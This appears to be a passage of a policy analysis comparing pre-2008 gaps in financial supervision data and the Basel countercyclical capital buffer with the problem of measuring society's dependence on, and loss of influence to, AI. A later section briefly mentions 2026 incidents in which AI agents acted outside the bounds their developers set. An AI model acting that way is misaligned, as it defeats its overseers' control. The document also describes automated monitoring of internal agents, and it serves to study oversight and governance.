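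Eichner and colleagues cite an estimate that gross repos in the United States totaled about $10 trillion at the end of 2007. This was about twice as much as five years earlier, and over seven times the net figure in the official accounts. Hannoun (2010), then deputy general manager of the BIS, said in his speech *Information gaps* that every important short-term funding market had suffered major disruption in the crisis, and that officials could not really see any of these markets in their aggregate data.

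The missing $10 trillion was a huge sum, but dealers must have known their gross positions, because they needed them to calculate their net ones. A different reporting form would have shown supervisors most of what was missing.

### Bad data or bad reading

Borio thinks better statistics alone would not have let policymakers foresee the crisis, because the main failure was in interpreting the data. Some people saw a sustainable credit boom where others saw a dangerous one, and nobody could tell from the data alone who was right. Michael Brosnan, who supervised large banks for the American government, told American Banker that even with perfect real-time systems, somebody would still have needed the discipline to say that American house prices could fall a long way. *Integrating the Economic Accounts* (2010), a conference paper, calls it "disappointing and puzzling" that economists evaluated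 the new financial products so little before the crisis, when so many explained them clearly afterwards.

According to Borio, simple indicators could have given a warning. A banking crisis becomes more likely when credit and property prices both rise far above their long-run trends. Supervisors could have used these indicators without understanding SIVs, because they rely only on features common to most banking crises. By contrast, he reports that every stress test of a whole financial system before the crisis failed to reveal the weaknesses.

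Borio had helped design the indicators, so he was not a neutral judge of them, but he had put them to a fairly demanding test. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, he and Drehmann set the warning thresholds using data from 18 industrial countries up to 2003, then checked whether they would have given warnings between 2004 and 2008. An indicator that combined credit with property and share prices would have given warnings for several countries that got into trouble, including the United States. It missed countries whose banks lost money abroad without a boom at home.

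Lower thresholds catch more crises but also produce more false alarms. With one choice of thresholds, the indicator would have caught 10 of the 13 crises before 2004 and given a false alarm in about 4 percent of the periods without a crisis. With so few crises, catching or missing one more changes the share caught by nearly eight percentage points.

Borio is probably right that most officials misread the boom, but some of the misreading came from gaps in the statistics. The original version of his indicator, which he and another economist published in 2002, used only credit and share prices. They knew that property prices mattered, but the available data series were too short or too patchy. Borio and Drehmann found that the original version gave no warning of the crisis. An official who followed it in 2006 would have missed the danger because of poor data, however well she interpreted what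 she had.

The test also bears on Mehta's claim that market prices give bank supervisors information that AI regulators lack. Share prices and the interest rates that banks pay are available every day, whereas property statistics are slow and unreliable, yet the test's result depended on the property statistics. The BIS shows that in the years before the crisis, lenders asked for unusually little extra interest to cover the risk that large banks would default, and asked for much more only once the trouble had become obvious.

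Borio compares these prices to thermometers rather than barometers, because they measure distress that is already present but don't help forecast it. He thinks low prices for risk are often a sign that people are taking too much of it. Lenders who feel safe charge little and lend a lot, so market prices in 2006 would have reassured a supervisor just when she had most reason to worry.

Market prices help identify which bank is in trouble once trouble has started. House prices show how far an asset's value has moved from its usual level, whatever investors think about risk. But the daily repricing of banks' risk gave supervisors little advantage against dangers that built up over years. Structural AI risk would also build up slowly, so the lack of such prices is a smaller handicap than Mehta's comparison implies.

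### How watching one kind of debt moved the risk to another

Supervisors can also miss a risk because firms respond to monitoring by changing how they take it. Eichner and colleagues give the example of Drexel Burnham Lambert, an investment firm that failed in 1990. Drexel had relied heavily on commercial paper, which is unsecured, so its lenders had no collateral to fall back on if they lost confidence in the firm. Regulators and analysts responded by tracking how much unsecured short-term debt securities firms had. The firms moved to repos, where the lender holds securities as collateral, and told investors how little unsecured debt they used.

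Bear Stearns explained in its annual report for 2006 that it preferred secured funding because unsecured lenders might refuse to renew their loans. It nearly collapsed in March 2008 after repo lenders pulled back.

Repos had been safer in 1990, when almost all the collateral was debt of the US government and its agencies, which usually gains value in a panic. By 2007, on some estimates, such debt made up only about a third of the collateral, and much of the rest was harder to sell in a crisis. Many lenders also watched the health of the securities firms they lent to, and stopped lending when a firm looked weak. The firms had assumed that lenders cared only about the collateral.

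Something similar happened with mortgage securities. After several firms lost money on the riskiest slices in the late 1980s and early 1990s, managers and regulators made sure that banks sold such slices. To sell them, banks had to offer generous returns, which left less money for the other slices and made the middle ones hard to sell. Some banks bundled the middle slices into new securities, most of which got the highest credit rating but paid too little to attract buyers, so the banks kept them. Controls designed to catch low-rated slices did not catch these, and Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS ended up with tens of billions of dollars' worth.

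Eichner and colleagues conclude that just collecting the figures that were missing in 2008 could make matters worse, because risk may move again while supervisors study the places where it hid before. Borio also expects risk to move, since credit tends to flow towards less regulated lenders during a boom. Eichner and colleagues would use national totals to see roughly where something odd is happening, and only then have specialists choose and gather detailed data on that area.

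This division of labour makes sense because totals are harder to evade than detailed measures. A firm can replace commercial paper with repos, but it cannot borrow without somebody lending. It can still move the debt to a part of the economy where reporting is poor, so the method reduces evasion but does not eliminate it. Eichner and colleagues think a better understanding could have limited the damage from the crisis, but they do not claim that the method would have prevented it, since that would also have required timely judgements and forceful action.

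### Supervisors could name the figures they lacked

An official worried about repos in 2005 could have asked dealers for their gross positions by type of collateral. If she worried about SIVs, she could have asked Citigroup what it would do if nobody bought the SIVs' commercial paper. That question was clear, though Citigroup's answer might have been unreliable because the bank may not have decided.

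She would have known what to ask because economists already had an account of how banking systems fail. Like Danielsson and Uthemann, Eichner and colleagues describe the main weaknesses of 2008 as familiar from earlier crises. Firms borrowed too much, used short-term debt to pay for assets they could not sell quickly, and held many of the same assets as each other.

This framework was far from complete. In 2011, the BIS wrote that there was still no unified theory of how to identify and measure systemic risk. Many officials also failed to use the framework they had. Anyone looking for long-term assets funded by short-term debt should have wanted to know who held the mortgages, but by Isaac's account hardly anyone did.

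The hindsight argument is therefore right that supervisors lacked detailed data and that market prices did little to make up for it. But it goes too far if it implies that supervisors started with nothing. They could describe most of the missing figures, usually knew what sort of firm would have them, and could check one party's answer against another's. In finance, more reporting could close most of these gaps. Financial regulators built tools despite the gaps, but this is only weak evidence that AI regulators could manage without knowing which data they need.

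## What can be seen of society's dependence on AI now

Government surveys count the firms that use AI, AI developers keep records of what people ask their systems to do, and one developer publishes the share of its own research that AI leads. Most of the available figures describe adoption, which is whether people use AI at all, rather than dependence. A firm can use AI every day and still manage without it. Even if a firm does depend on AI, that doesn't mean anybody has lost influence over what it does.

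### Firms that answer yes

The US Census Bureau asks firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17 and 20 percent said yes, and between 20 and 23 percent expected to be using it within six months (*Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Such expectations have been fairly accurate. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that use at the end of June was in line with that.

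In November 2025 the Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in any business function. The old question left out a bakery that used AI only to write advertisements or sort its invoices. EIG, an American research group, reports that the share of firms using AI was 10 percent in September 2025 on the old question and 17.3 percent in November on the new one. Most of this rise of almost three quarters in two months presumably came from the change in wording, since the share measured by the old question had taken about twenty months to rise from 4.6 percent to 10 percent.

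The new question is better, but its results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A measure like the credit-to-GDP gap compares today's figure with a long-run trend, and less than a year of data from the new question is too little to establish one.

The share of firms also understates how many people work where AI is in use, because large firms use it more. In spring 2026, 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees said they used AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32 percent of workers, though not all of those workers necessarily used AI themselves. Poleg's *Data Dashboard* shows a similar pattern on 9 August, the latest date it covers, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest reported using AI.

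A florist who asked a chatbot to draft one email and an insurer whose AI settles most of its claims would both count as a yes. The working paper also covers which business functions and tasks involve AI, which would help to separate these two cases. But an official who knows that an insurer uses AI for claims still does not know whether the insurer could stop using it.

### What developers can see

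Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) notes that only AI providers can see directly what people do with their tools. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, publishes some of what it sees in its Economic Index. Anthropic (2026) covers conversations on Claude.ai, mostly with consumers, and requests sent to Claude by other companies' software, mostly from businesses.

The Index distinguishes augmentation, where a person works through a task with Claude, from automation, where the person hands the task over. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. Automation had been more common in the previous edition, but people may not have become less willing to delegate, because Anthropic had also changed the product, for example by letting Claude create files. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic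 found automation in 77 percent of business use, compared with about half of Claude.ai use. This difference is unsurprising, since businesses can use programs to send requests automatically, often with no person there to discuss the answer.

These figures come closer to measuring delegation than the Census figures do, but they weight every conversation equally. If a woman spends an hour discussing with Claude whether to leave her husband and then follows its recommendation, that would probably count as augmentation. If an accountant has Claude reformat 500 invoices, that counts as automation. The accountant has handed over more work, but the woman has let Claude influence something much more important.

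*Who's in Charge?*, a study from early 2026, tries to measure this sort of influence. It looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that they could leave users with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. The rate was highest, at about 8 percent, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Software development made up about 40 percent of use but carried minimal risk. Apparent cases of actual disempowerment followed a similar pattern at lower rates.

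The amount of use is therefore a poor guide to AI's influence over individuals, since the most common use was among the least worrying. But gradual disempowerment involves more than influence over individuals. If a programmer has Claude write her code and keeps her own beliefs and values, a study of conversations would classify her as safe, even though her employer may no longer need her a year later.

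Researchers can check some of the labels that AI models give to conversations against automatic records. In a study of Claude Code, its programming tool, Anthropic had a model label each session by the kind of work it involved. The automatic records showed changes to code in more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. Researchers have no such record for checking a label for whether a woman's decision to leave her husband was really her own.

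Other developers hold records of their own users, but a firm that runs a freely available model on its own computers may not appear in any developer's records. More generally, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the data infrastructure for tracking AI's effects as struggling to keep up. Payments would allow a partial check, because what a firm spends on an AI service should match what the provider received from it, much as one party's debt is another's asset. But two firms that pay the same amount may have handed very different decisions to AI.

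### AI's share of the work at one company

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, where AI "leads," it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

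Claude led under 1 percent of this work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August. None of the work was fully autonomous, but more than 90 percent was at least collaborative, meaning that AI did large parts of it, even if under close human direction.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If the models overrate AI's contribution by about the same amount each time, the rise in the ratings is more trustworthy than their level. But this doesn't hold if staff now record more of what Claude does, or if the models rate differently from before.

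Even a perfectly accurate index would not measure whether people could take the work back. Anthropic's researchers led nearly all of it in February, so most of them could presumably have done so again in August, though more slowly. If the index were still at 26 percent ten years later, and nobody the company had hired since had ever done that quarter of the work, it would depend on AI much more than it did in August.

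We may learn more about influence from the figures on supervision. In August about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases, or one for every 2,000 transcripts flagged. AI therefore does most of the supervising as well, although a person might learn more from 50 well-chosen cases than from 5,000 random ones.

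Outsiders have seen some of the underlying evidence. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, wrote *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff, and concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

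Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Securities dealers did not have that second reason for keeping their gross repo positions private. It is a reason not to publish the details, but a regulator could still read them in confidence.

Even with access, some questions remained open. METR reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain what to make of it. Their question was much narrower than how far a society depends on AI.

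Developers also decide which data series to publish. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the company's internal measurements of how well its models predict text, where a lower number is better. The number fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. These figures help track what models can do, but they don't measure dependence, because people can come to depend on a mediocre model or make little use of an excellent one.

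### What financial regulators know about AI in finance

Financial regulators should find it easier than other officials to see dependence on AI, since they already collect reports from the firms they supervise. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, asked its members in early 2025 how they monitor AI. It received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation.

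The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that a large majority of the financial authorities it covered collected data on AI adoption. Most relied on surveys, which were usually voluntary and held at irregular intervals. Only just over half of the authorities with such data published totals. Some authorities used an international definition of AI, others wrote their own, and a few had none, so a bank that counts as an AI user in one country might not in another.

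The authorities knew much less about what would happen if the AI failed or misled many firms at once. Only a few asked firms how critical their AI applications were. Few collected data on whether AI was leading firms to trade in the same direction, the danger most like many banks selling the same securities in the same week. Many collected general reports on cyber incidents and firms' reliance on outside suppliers, but it was hard to separate AI's role in them.

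The Board proposes indicators for some of this dependence, including how critical an AI provider is and how easily a firm could replace it. It also reports that financial firms so far seemed to use little generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in critical functions. That finding is reassuring, but it is based on the same limited monitoring.

These gaps resemble the ones before 2008. The authorities can name the information they want, and firms could provide most of it. But the indicators concern financial stability, so a bank that could switch AI providers overnight would look safe even if nobody there could still do the work without AI.

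### What Kulveit and colleagues would count

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure disempowerment itself. In the economy, they would track the share of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and AI's share of national output, counted separately from labour and capital. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes mainly from AI, and how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems are. In politics, they would track AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security forces, how complex legislation is, and how well traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes.

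Some of these measures resemble work statisticians already do. A broadcaster could report which programmes AI had written. AI's share of output is harder to measure because AI systems do not generally own anything. When a firm pays for an AI service, the money becomes wages for the provider's staff, profit for its owners, and income for its suppliers. Someone would have to decide how much of that profit to attribute to AI and how much to the buildings, the brand or a lucky contract.

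The share of corporate decisions made by AI depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose a company wants to buy a competitor. AI reviews 400 firms and recommends three, and the directors spend a day choosing among them. People made the decision if the whole purchase counts as one, but AI made 397 out of 400 if each rejection counts separately. Even complete company records could support either figure.

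Complex legislation is a weaker sign of dependence, because laws were hard to read long before AI. A legislature could also use AI to write simpler laws while leaving more of their content to AI. The indicator would then improve while people's influence over the laws fell.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that for many of the systems they want to measure, "we lack external reference points to measure their degree of alignment". They use "alignment" to mean how well a system satisfies what people want. They also list as unsolved how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and how to identify the thresholds beyond which that influence is in serious danger.

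### Two insurers

Suppose two insurers each receive 1,000 claims a week. At both, AI settles 400 and people settle 600, so AI makes 40 percent of the decisions. A claims handler working without AI can settle 20 claims a week. The first insurer employs 50 handlers, who spend part of their time checking the AI's work. The second employs 30.

If the AI stopped, the first insurer's handlers could settle all 1,000 claims a week, but the second insurer's could settle only 600, leaving a backlog that grew by 400 a week. If the second insurer needed six months to hire and train another 20 people, over 10,000 claims would be waiting by the time they started.

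Both insurers would say yes to the Census Bureau, and the developer's logs would show the same number of requests from each. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to collect at least the following:

- how many employees can settle claims without AI, and when each of them last did so;
- how long it would take to hire and train the others;
- whether the insurer still has instructions and software that people can use for the job;
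- what the work would cost without AI, and whether the insurer could bear that cost while its competitors kept their AI;
- how many claims the insurer settled, and how well, when it last tried a week without AI.

The last item would probably be worth more than the rest together, because firms tend to be optimistic about plans they have never tried.

The regulator could not simply add up the answers. If ten insurers like the second one operated in a country with 60 experienced claims handlers looking for work, each could truthfully report that it would have no trouble finding 20 people, but together they would need 200. This is the fallacy of composition that Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues found in the older bank rules. The remedy is to count the handlers in the whole country as well as those at each firm, which is tedious but straightforward.

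The discussion so far covers what happens when the AI stops working, but gradual disempowerment depends more on what happens when people stop working. Suppose the first insurer's AI could settle all 1,000 claims. Its 50 handlers would protect the insurer if the AI failed, but they would gain little by going on strike. Suppose also that the second insurer's staff settle 600 difficult claims that its AI cannot handle. If they went on strike, more than half the work would stop. The second insurer therefore depends more than the first on both its AI and its staff. A regulator who used dependence on AI as a proxy for lost influence would wrongly conclude that the second insurer's staff had lost more influence than the first's.

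A regulator could also investigate how much a firm depends on people, for example by asking which insurance claims its AI may settle alone and testing the AI on the others. But needing people is only one reason to treat them well. An insurer that could do without its staff might still listen to them because the law requires it or because its owners think it right. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such reasons are weaker when people are not needed. That may well be true, but measuring how much a firm needs people would not show how much weaker those reasons become.

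### Missing records or a missing quantity

Where data on society's dependence on AI exists but isn't shared, the difference between AI and finance is one of degree. Developers have logs, firms know whom they employ, and both could report more if a law required it. Financial supervisors were in much the same position with mortgages, because commercial records existed that they didn't have. A regulator might need several years to find out how far insurers depend on AI, but she could begin with the list above.

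It is less clear whether the same holds for influence. The best argument that it does is that influence can be tracked without a single measure. A government could track how much output a strike would stop, what share of its taxes comes from wages, and how many officials would have to cooperate before it could carry out an unpopular order. People can already identify each of these, so finding good ways to measure them would be the same kind of work that finance did. Bank supervisors never had one agreed measure of stability either, but they still found it useful to measure capital and short-term debt.

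The best case for a difference in kind is that no one could tell from these parts when something had gone wrong. If the share of taxes from wages fell from 60 percent to 40 percent while more people voted and public services improved, people could accept all these figures and still disagree about whether citizens had lost influence. Supervisors who misjudge a bank's capital eventually find out, because a bank with too little may be unable to pay its debts. Kulveit and colleagues lack that sort of external reference point. Nothing comparable would happen to a government that had slowly stopped needing its citizens, at least until it did something to them that they could no longer prevent.

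The first case is convincing for dependence, both of firms on AI and of institutions on people, because someone could in principle turn off the AI or send the staff home and observe the result. The second case is currently stronger for influence. A regulator who collected everything on the list from every insurer could estimate how many would be in trouble if the AI stopped. If she also tested what the AI could do without the staff, she might find that strikes had become half as effective. But she would need an agreed standard for how much influence people should have before she could call that a failure.

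## How much crisis experience the builders of the tools had

The people who built macroprudential tools after 2008 had over a hundred earlier banking crises to study, about six, or perhaps only one, depending on how closely a crisis had to resemble 2008 to count. The hindsight argument relies on the two smaller counts, but the designers of the countercyclical capital buffer used more crises than either. No society has yet lost its influence to AI, so the designers of similar tools for gradual disempowerment would have no cases to study.

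### From 122 crises to one

Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, record 164 systemic banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases, and 122 of the 164 began before 2007. They generally count an episode as a crisis if the banking system shows serious distress, such as bank runs or heavy losses, and the government takes at least three of six major measures. These include nationalising important banks, guaranteeing banks' debts, and lending banks more than 5 percent of what they owe to depositors and foreigners. Very severe losses are enough on their own, for example if repairing the banks costs the government more than 5 percent of GDP.

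Laeven and Valencia acknowledge they chose these thresholds by judgement. Credit Suisse, which held about 14 percent of Swiss banking assets, failed in March 2023, and the Swiss central bank's emergency lending came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities. That was just under the threshold, and the government took few other measures, so Laeven and Valencia do not count the episode. They think quick action by the Swiss authorities prevented wider damage, which suggests that good crisis management can keep an episode out of the record.

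Most of the 122 crises happened in poor or middle-income countries. The only ones in countries that had long been rich were in Spain in 1977, the United States in 1988 (a borderline case), Finland, Norway and Sweden in 1991, and Japan in 1997. Some might also count Israel, Kuwait or South Korea, but the list would still be short.

Even these six crises differ from 2008, because in most of the six countries companies and households borrowed mainly from banks. In the United States, much more of the money came through markets, where investors buy securities backed by loans, and this kind of finance broke down in 2008. If only crises in market-based systems count, the American crisis of 1988 is the one clear candidate. But the lenders that failed then were mostly savings and loan associations, which made mortgages with money from insured depositors and had little in common with structured investment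 vehicles (SIVs).

Laeven and Valencia mention other economists who have looked further back. Reinhart and Rogoff's history of crises covers eight centuries, and Schularick and Taylor study 1870 to 2008 in a smaller group of countries. A longer history adds crises in rich countries, but these tend to be even less like 2008. Most depositors in 1890, for example, had no insurance, so they had more reason to run.

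Whether a crisis is comparable also depends on what a regulator wants to learn from it. Finland's 1991 crisis would tell her very little about how repo lenders behave in a panic, but it is an excellent case for studying whether banks get into trouble after lending has grown faster than the economy. Several recent crises, including those in Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan, would not help her with either question. Laeven and Valencia attribute them largely to the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014.

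So there is no single number of comparable crises. The hindsight argument is right that regulators had few precedents for a run on repos or SIVs, but it is much less convincing about credit booms, which the countercyclical capital buffer deals with.

### How past crises set the buffer

The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to turn credit figures into a suggested buffer. The Committee, which sets international standards for banks, starts with the ratio of private credit to GDP. It then subtracts the ratio's estimated long-run trend to get the credit-to-GDP gap, in percentage points.

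To estimate the trend, the Committee uses a standard statistical method called the Hodrick-Prescott filter. The filter picks the trend line that makes this sum as small as possible:

sum of (ratio − trend)² + λ × sum of (change in the trend's slope)²

The first part of the sum grows when the line moves away from the data, and the second grows when the line bends. A larger λ therefore gives a straighter line. Economists usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data on business cycles, but the Committee sets it at 400,000 because credit cycles last longer. The Committee also uses only the data officials would have had at each date.

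The suggested buffer, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, is:

- 0 if the gap is 2 or less;
- 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8 if the gap is between 2 and 10;
- 2.5 if the gap is 10 or more.

In the first quarter of 2006, private credit in the United Kingdom was 134.3 percent of GDP and the trend was 128.1 percent. The gap was 6.2 percentage points, so the suggested buffer would have been 2.5 × (6.2 − 2) / 8, or about 1.3 percent of risk-weighted assets. A bank with £100 billion of these assets would have needed an extra £1.3 billion of capital. Two quarters later the gap reached 10 points, and the suggested buffer would have been the full 2.5 percent. But banks get up to a year's notice of an increase, so the full buffer might have come into force only in the third quarter of 2007, just as the crisis began.

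The Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises. It wanted the gap to cross the lower threshold two or three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. It wanted the upper threshold to be low enough that the buffer would have been full before major crises, such as Japan's in the 1990s. To check this, it compared the gap in the five years before 24 crises in 20 countries. Fifteen began before 2007, and the other nine were part of the crisis that had prompted the reform.

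To get even 15 earlier crises, the Committee had to include fairly mild ones. Laeven and Valencia's list omits eight of them, which occurred in Australia, Denmark, France, Italy, New Zealand, South Africa, Spain and the United Kingdom between 1987 and 1994.

In 19 of the 24 cases, the gap averaged more than 2 in the year before the crisis, and in 15 it averaged more than 10. The table shows some of the Committee's figures and the buffer the formula gives for each.

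| Crisis | Average gap in the year before | Suggested buffer (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ireland, 2008 | 53.2 | 2.5 |
| Sweden, 1991 | 12.2 | 2.5 |
| United States, 2007 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| United States, 1988 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| Japan, 1992 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| South Africa, 1989 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Germany, 2007 | −11.2 | 0 |

Japan's gap had averaged almost 12 two years before that, so its banks would have built up a buffer, but officials following the formula would then have removed most of it before the crisis. Germany had no credit boom of its own, and the Committee attributes its crisis to exposures abroad.

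Having many crises to study also helped the Committee reject indicators that had worked only once or twice. Bank profits would have given good warnings before 2007 in the United States and the United Kingdom, and in Spain in the early 1990s, but they did badly elsewhere. The extra interest that companies pay to borrow also worked well around 2007, falling beforehand and rising quickly once trouble started. It did worse when judged over several American cycles, because it made the episode around the 2001 recession look more serious than the one in the late 1980s. An economist who had studied only the American crisis of 2007 might have based the buffer on either indicator.

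### How far officials can trust the gap

The Committee's results look better than they should because it used the same crises to choose the thresholds and show that they worked. *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011) used a larger sample of more than 40 crises in 36 countries. It also found that the gap was the best single guide to when banks should build up capital, because the gap tended to rise three or four years before a crisis and gave few false alarms. This is useful support but not an independent test, since Borio was again judging his own indicator and many of the crises were presumably the same.

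The gap is a poor guide to when banks should be allowed to run the buffer down. Once a crisis starts, credit often keeps growing for a while because companies borrow under existing agreements, and a fall in GDP pushes the ratio up further. The British gap reached 23.8 in early 2009, so the formula would still have set a full buffer when banks most needed to use it. Drehmann and colleagues conclude that every indicator sometimes gives false signals and that officials have to use judgement. The Committee agrees, and while it expects national authorities to calculate and publish the suggested buffer, it lets them depart from it if they explain why.

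*The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) raises a more basic problem. It compares the American gap as officials would have calculated it at the time with the gap calculated later, with more years of data. The differences were about as large as the gap itself. Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explained little of this, and the differences arose mainly because nobody can tell where a trend is going from its latest point.

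Suppose credit rises from 100 to 110 percent of GDP. If it keeps rising, an economist looking back will draw a steep trend and find that 110 was close to normal. If it falls back to 100, 110 will look like the top of a boom. Officials following the gap between credit and its trend would have asked American banks for extra capital at the end of 2001 and in mid-2003, but the gap calculated with later data shows no need for it. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that banks might have responded by cutting lending substantially, soon after a recession, although loan rates would have risen only modestly.

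Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but think some critics misunderstand what the buffer is for. The Committee's test also answers the problem that Edge and Meisenzahl raise fairly well. It measured the gap against a trend that relied only on earlier data, and the gap still rose before most of the crises. A warning can be useful even if a later calculation would have given a different number.

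It is harder to say whether 2001 and 2003 were false alarms. By the Committee's figures, the American gap averaged more than 7 in every year from 2001 to 2007. A critic could say that the warning came up to six years too early. A defender could answer that a credit boom lasted the whole period and that banks should have been building up capital during it. Only one American crisis followed, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

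### What crises have in common

Borio thinks such indicators work because they focus on "what is common to the various episodes" and ignore the differences. A Finnish bank that lent too much against property in 1989 had little in common with an American investor who bought subprime securities in 2006, but in both countries credit had grown much faster than the economy.

The Committee also counts all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whoever the lender is. If a bank sells its mortgages to an SIV, the borrowers still owe the money, and the ratio stays the same.

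The buffer's designers had few close precedents, so they combined crises that differed in almost every detail and kept only what the crises shared. But the result is not very informative. Borio describes it as a signal for officials to investigate that doesn't show where the weakness lies or how a crisis would unfold.

To combine crises in this way, economists need some idea of which common feature matters and rough agreement on which episodes were crises. In banking, they mostly agree on the episodes. The Basel Committee dates Japan's crisis from 1992 and Laeven and Valencia date it from 1997, but both count it as a crisis.

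The hindsight argument is right that much of this research came late. Laeven and Valencia published the first version of their database in 2008. *A Systematic Review of Early Warning Systems in Finance* (Namaki, Eyvazloo and Ramtinnia, 2023) reviewed 616 papers and found that more than 90 percent had appeared after 2006. But economists could still study earlier crises using the figures that governments and banks had left behind.

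### Substitutes for a crisis record in AI

No country has gone through gradual disempowerment by AI from beginning to end. Perhaps researchers could do what the buffer's designers did and combine cases that look different but share the feature that matters. For gradual disempowerment, that feature is institutions coming to need people less.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted outside the bounds their developers set are evidence about accidents, not structural AI risk. The developers did not want this behavior, and better containment might have prevented it. Structural AI risk can grow even when every agent stays within its bounds.

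Earlier technological transitions would supply the most cases. Power looms, tractors and computers all replaced much human work, but people as a whole kept their influence. In nineteenth-century Britain, Parliament repeatedly extended the right to vote while industry mechanised. But the new factories needed many workers, and the state still needed taxpayers and soldiers. Machines greatly reduced the need for particular groups, such as handloom weavers, but not for people in general. Using these transitions to judge the danger of disempowerment is a bit like testing the credit gap only in countries that never had a credit boom.

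Someone who expects AI to create as many jobs as it destroys will reject this comparison and regard the earlier transitions as excellent precedents. As with banking crises, the answer depends on which cases count as comparable. But here the disagreement is about what AI will do, which further study of the looms won't resolve.

Rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar resources, are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Researchers can also study them quantitatively by recording, for each country, when resource income began to replace taxes, how much it replaced, and whether the government later cancelled elections, closed newspapers or spent less on schools. With enough countries, they might find a level of resource income above which these actions become more common.

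Many of these countries had weak elections or none before the oil money arrived, so it is hard to tell what the money changed. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This may mean that good institutions can survive when a government needs its citizens less. But Norway kept taxing its people heavily, so its government's need for them may never have fallen far.

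The comparison with resource states could also understate the danger from AI. Even a government with plenty of oil needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, and AI might eventually do much of that work. On the other hand, oil income often goes straight to the government, while profits from AI would go first to companies. A government that has to tax those companies is less independent than one that owns an oilfield, although it may end up listening to the companies instead of its citizens.

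Loss of skill after automation is much easier to study. An airline can test pilots in a simulator to see how well they fly without the autopilot after years of relying on it. A hospital can compare its doctors' unaided diagnoses before and after it introduces an AI system. Researchers could collect hundreds of such cases within a few years, and unlike bank supervisors, they could produce new ones on purpose. But these cases would mainly show whether people can still do the work. How much say those people have in running the organization may be a separate matter, since pilots who fly badly by hand may still have a strong union.

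The substitutes are probably more useful together than separately, since they cover jobs, taxes and skills. But in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, a loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely, and studying each area separately may not show these combined effects. Each of the Basel Committee's 24 cases was a crisis of a whole banking system, so it included any effects the parts had on one another, whereas none of the substitutes available for AI covers all the areas at once.

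### Whether zero is just a small number

With only five crises to study, the Basel Committee could still have chosen thresholds in the same way. The thresholds would have been less reliable, because one unusual crisis could have shifted them a lot, but data from another five crises would have improved them.

The method does not work without past crises. The Committee was looking for thresholds that would miss few crises and give few false alarms. If an official set the threshold for an AI warning so high that nothing could reach it, the warning would never give a false alarm, and it would have missed no past cases because there are none. It would meet the Committee's standard perfectly, even though it would be useless.

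AI governance has no crisis experience, but it may differ from finance only in degree. Finance gained its experience by having crises, and AI governance could gain some the same way if disempowerment affected one country or industry well before the others. Most of the crises on Laeven and Valencia's list were national or regional, and people elsewhere could learn from them. But if disempowerment came to most countries at about the same time, or if people could not reverse it, the first case would come too late to help anyone set a threshold.

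Loss of influence seems more likely to spread gradually from country to country than to happen everywhere at once, because countries differ a lot in how quickly they adopt AI and how their governments raise money. But competition between countries might speed up the spread, and if the loss takes decades, it might not be obvious to other countries until they were well into their own.

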